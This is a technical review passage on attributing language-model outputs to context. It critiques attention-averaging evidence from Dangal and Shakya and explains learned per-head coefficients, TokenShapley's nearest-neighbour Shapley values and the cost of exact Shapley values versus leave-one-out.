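These figures may not describe model behaviour. Dangal and Shakya report them as changes in "degradation", which they define earlier as the percentage by which attention falls with distance. If the word has the same meaning here, the experiment measured the effect of the bias on attention, not on predictions.

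A separate experiment measured behaviour by giving each model texts containing four facts about invented names and testing whether it ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84 per cent of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 58.5 per cent. Llama's attention also declines more steeply, so its lower score is what we would expect if attention did matter for retrieval. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless consider the result strong evidence that the decline in attention doesn't determine retrieval.

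Their data provide a better argument for the same conclusion. Both models improved from about 36 per cent as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, although attention fell sharply over that range. Even this comparison is confounded, because a larger distance to the target also changed the spacing between the facts.

They also found that inserting commas at likely clause boundaries damaged predictions less than inserting random words at random positions. They conclude from this and the other results that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of how much attention they receive. In a transformer, however, information in those hidden states can reach later tokens only through attention, so it is more defensible to conclude that the amount of attention a token receives is a poor measure of how much useful information later tokens get from it.

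### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging over heads ignores the possibility that some heads may be more informative than others and that attention can count against a token. In the invented example below, one of a model's three heads uses the first sentence as a sink, another attends to evidence for the answer, and the third attends to evidence against it.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
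|---|---|---|---|
| Sink head | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head for supporting evidence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Head for opposing evidence | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average attention | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Effect of deleting the sentence | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.3 |

The average of the three heads is nearly uniform, and it ranks the sentences in the reverse order of their effects. Multiplying the heads' weights by 0, 2 and −1 and adding the results gives 0.1, −0.4 and 1.3, which are the sentences' effects. The attention weights contained this information, but averaging cancelled it out. The negative coefficient also allows the combined score to be negative, which a single head's weights cannot be.

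Researchers can estimate such coefficients by deleting parts of many training texts and fitting a regression that predicts the effects from each head's attention. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) takes this approach. Most of the computation happens before the method is used. Leave-one-out needs one model run for each full text and one for each deletion, so a dataset the size of the BoolQ one would take 30,786 runs. Once the coefficients are known, a new text needs only one run.

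With three coefficients and three sentences, a regression can nearly always fit the effects perfectly, even if the heads are unrelated to them. A model with 512 heads has 512 coefficients, so the real test is whether they predict effects in texts not used to fit them. This requires each head to play roughly the same role from text to text. If a head attends to supporting evidence in some texts and opposing evidence in others, no fixed coefficient has the right sign for both. Methods that multiply attention by gradients avoid this problem by computing new coefficients for each text, but a gradient may poorly estimate the effect of a deletion.

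A low correlation for averaged attention is therefore evidence against averaging the weights, but not against every score that uses them. Good results with learned coefficients wouldn't validate ordinary heatmaps, because heatmaps don't show those coefficients, which are learned from deletion effects.

### Shapley values for generated answers

None of the three studies of attention compares it with estimated Shapley values. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for generated answers, but its comparison doesn't include attention, and its payoff isn't the language model's output.

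The method treats the tokens of the context as players. It stores each token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a generated token, it looks up the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to the text before that token. In the experiments, a coalition has a payoff of 1 if its closest entry holds the generated token, and 0 otherwise. Nearest-neighbour games of this kind have a fast exact solution, so the method needs no sampling.

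Suppose the model generated "1903", and the context contains "1903" and "1911". If the entry for "1903" is the closer match, its Shapley value is 1 and the value for "1911" is 0. If "1911" is closer, "1903" has a payoff of 1 alone but the two together have a payoff of 0, so the values are 0.5 and −0.5. These values measure how much each entry helps or hinders the lookup in finding "1903". They would be the same even if the model had learned the date in training and would have given the same answer without the context.

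This makes the method better suited to finding a source for a statement than to explaining why the model made it. On QuoteSum, where annotators had marked the passage behind each short answer, it found the right passage 92.5 per cent of the time for Llama, against 83.9 per cent for a method based on similar hidden states. Xiao and colleagues also removed the sentences that each method selected for news summaries and measured how far the summary's log probability fell. They compared their method with ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing random sets of sentences. The log probability fell by 1.01 with their method, by 1.38 with ContextCite using 64 random sets, and by 0.88 with ContextCite using 8.

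Comparing attention directly with the Shapley values of a language model's own output is feasible for short prompts. The BoolQ prompts in *Surrogate Fidelity* average about eight segments. Exact Shapley values for an eight-segment prompt would take 256 model runs, one for each subset of segments, compared with nine for leave-one-out.
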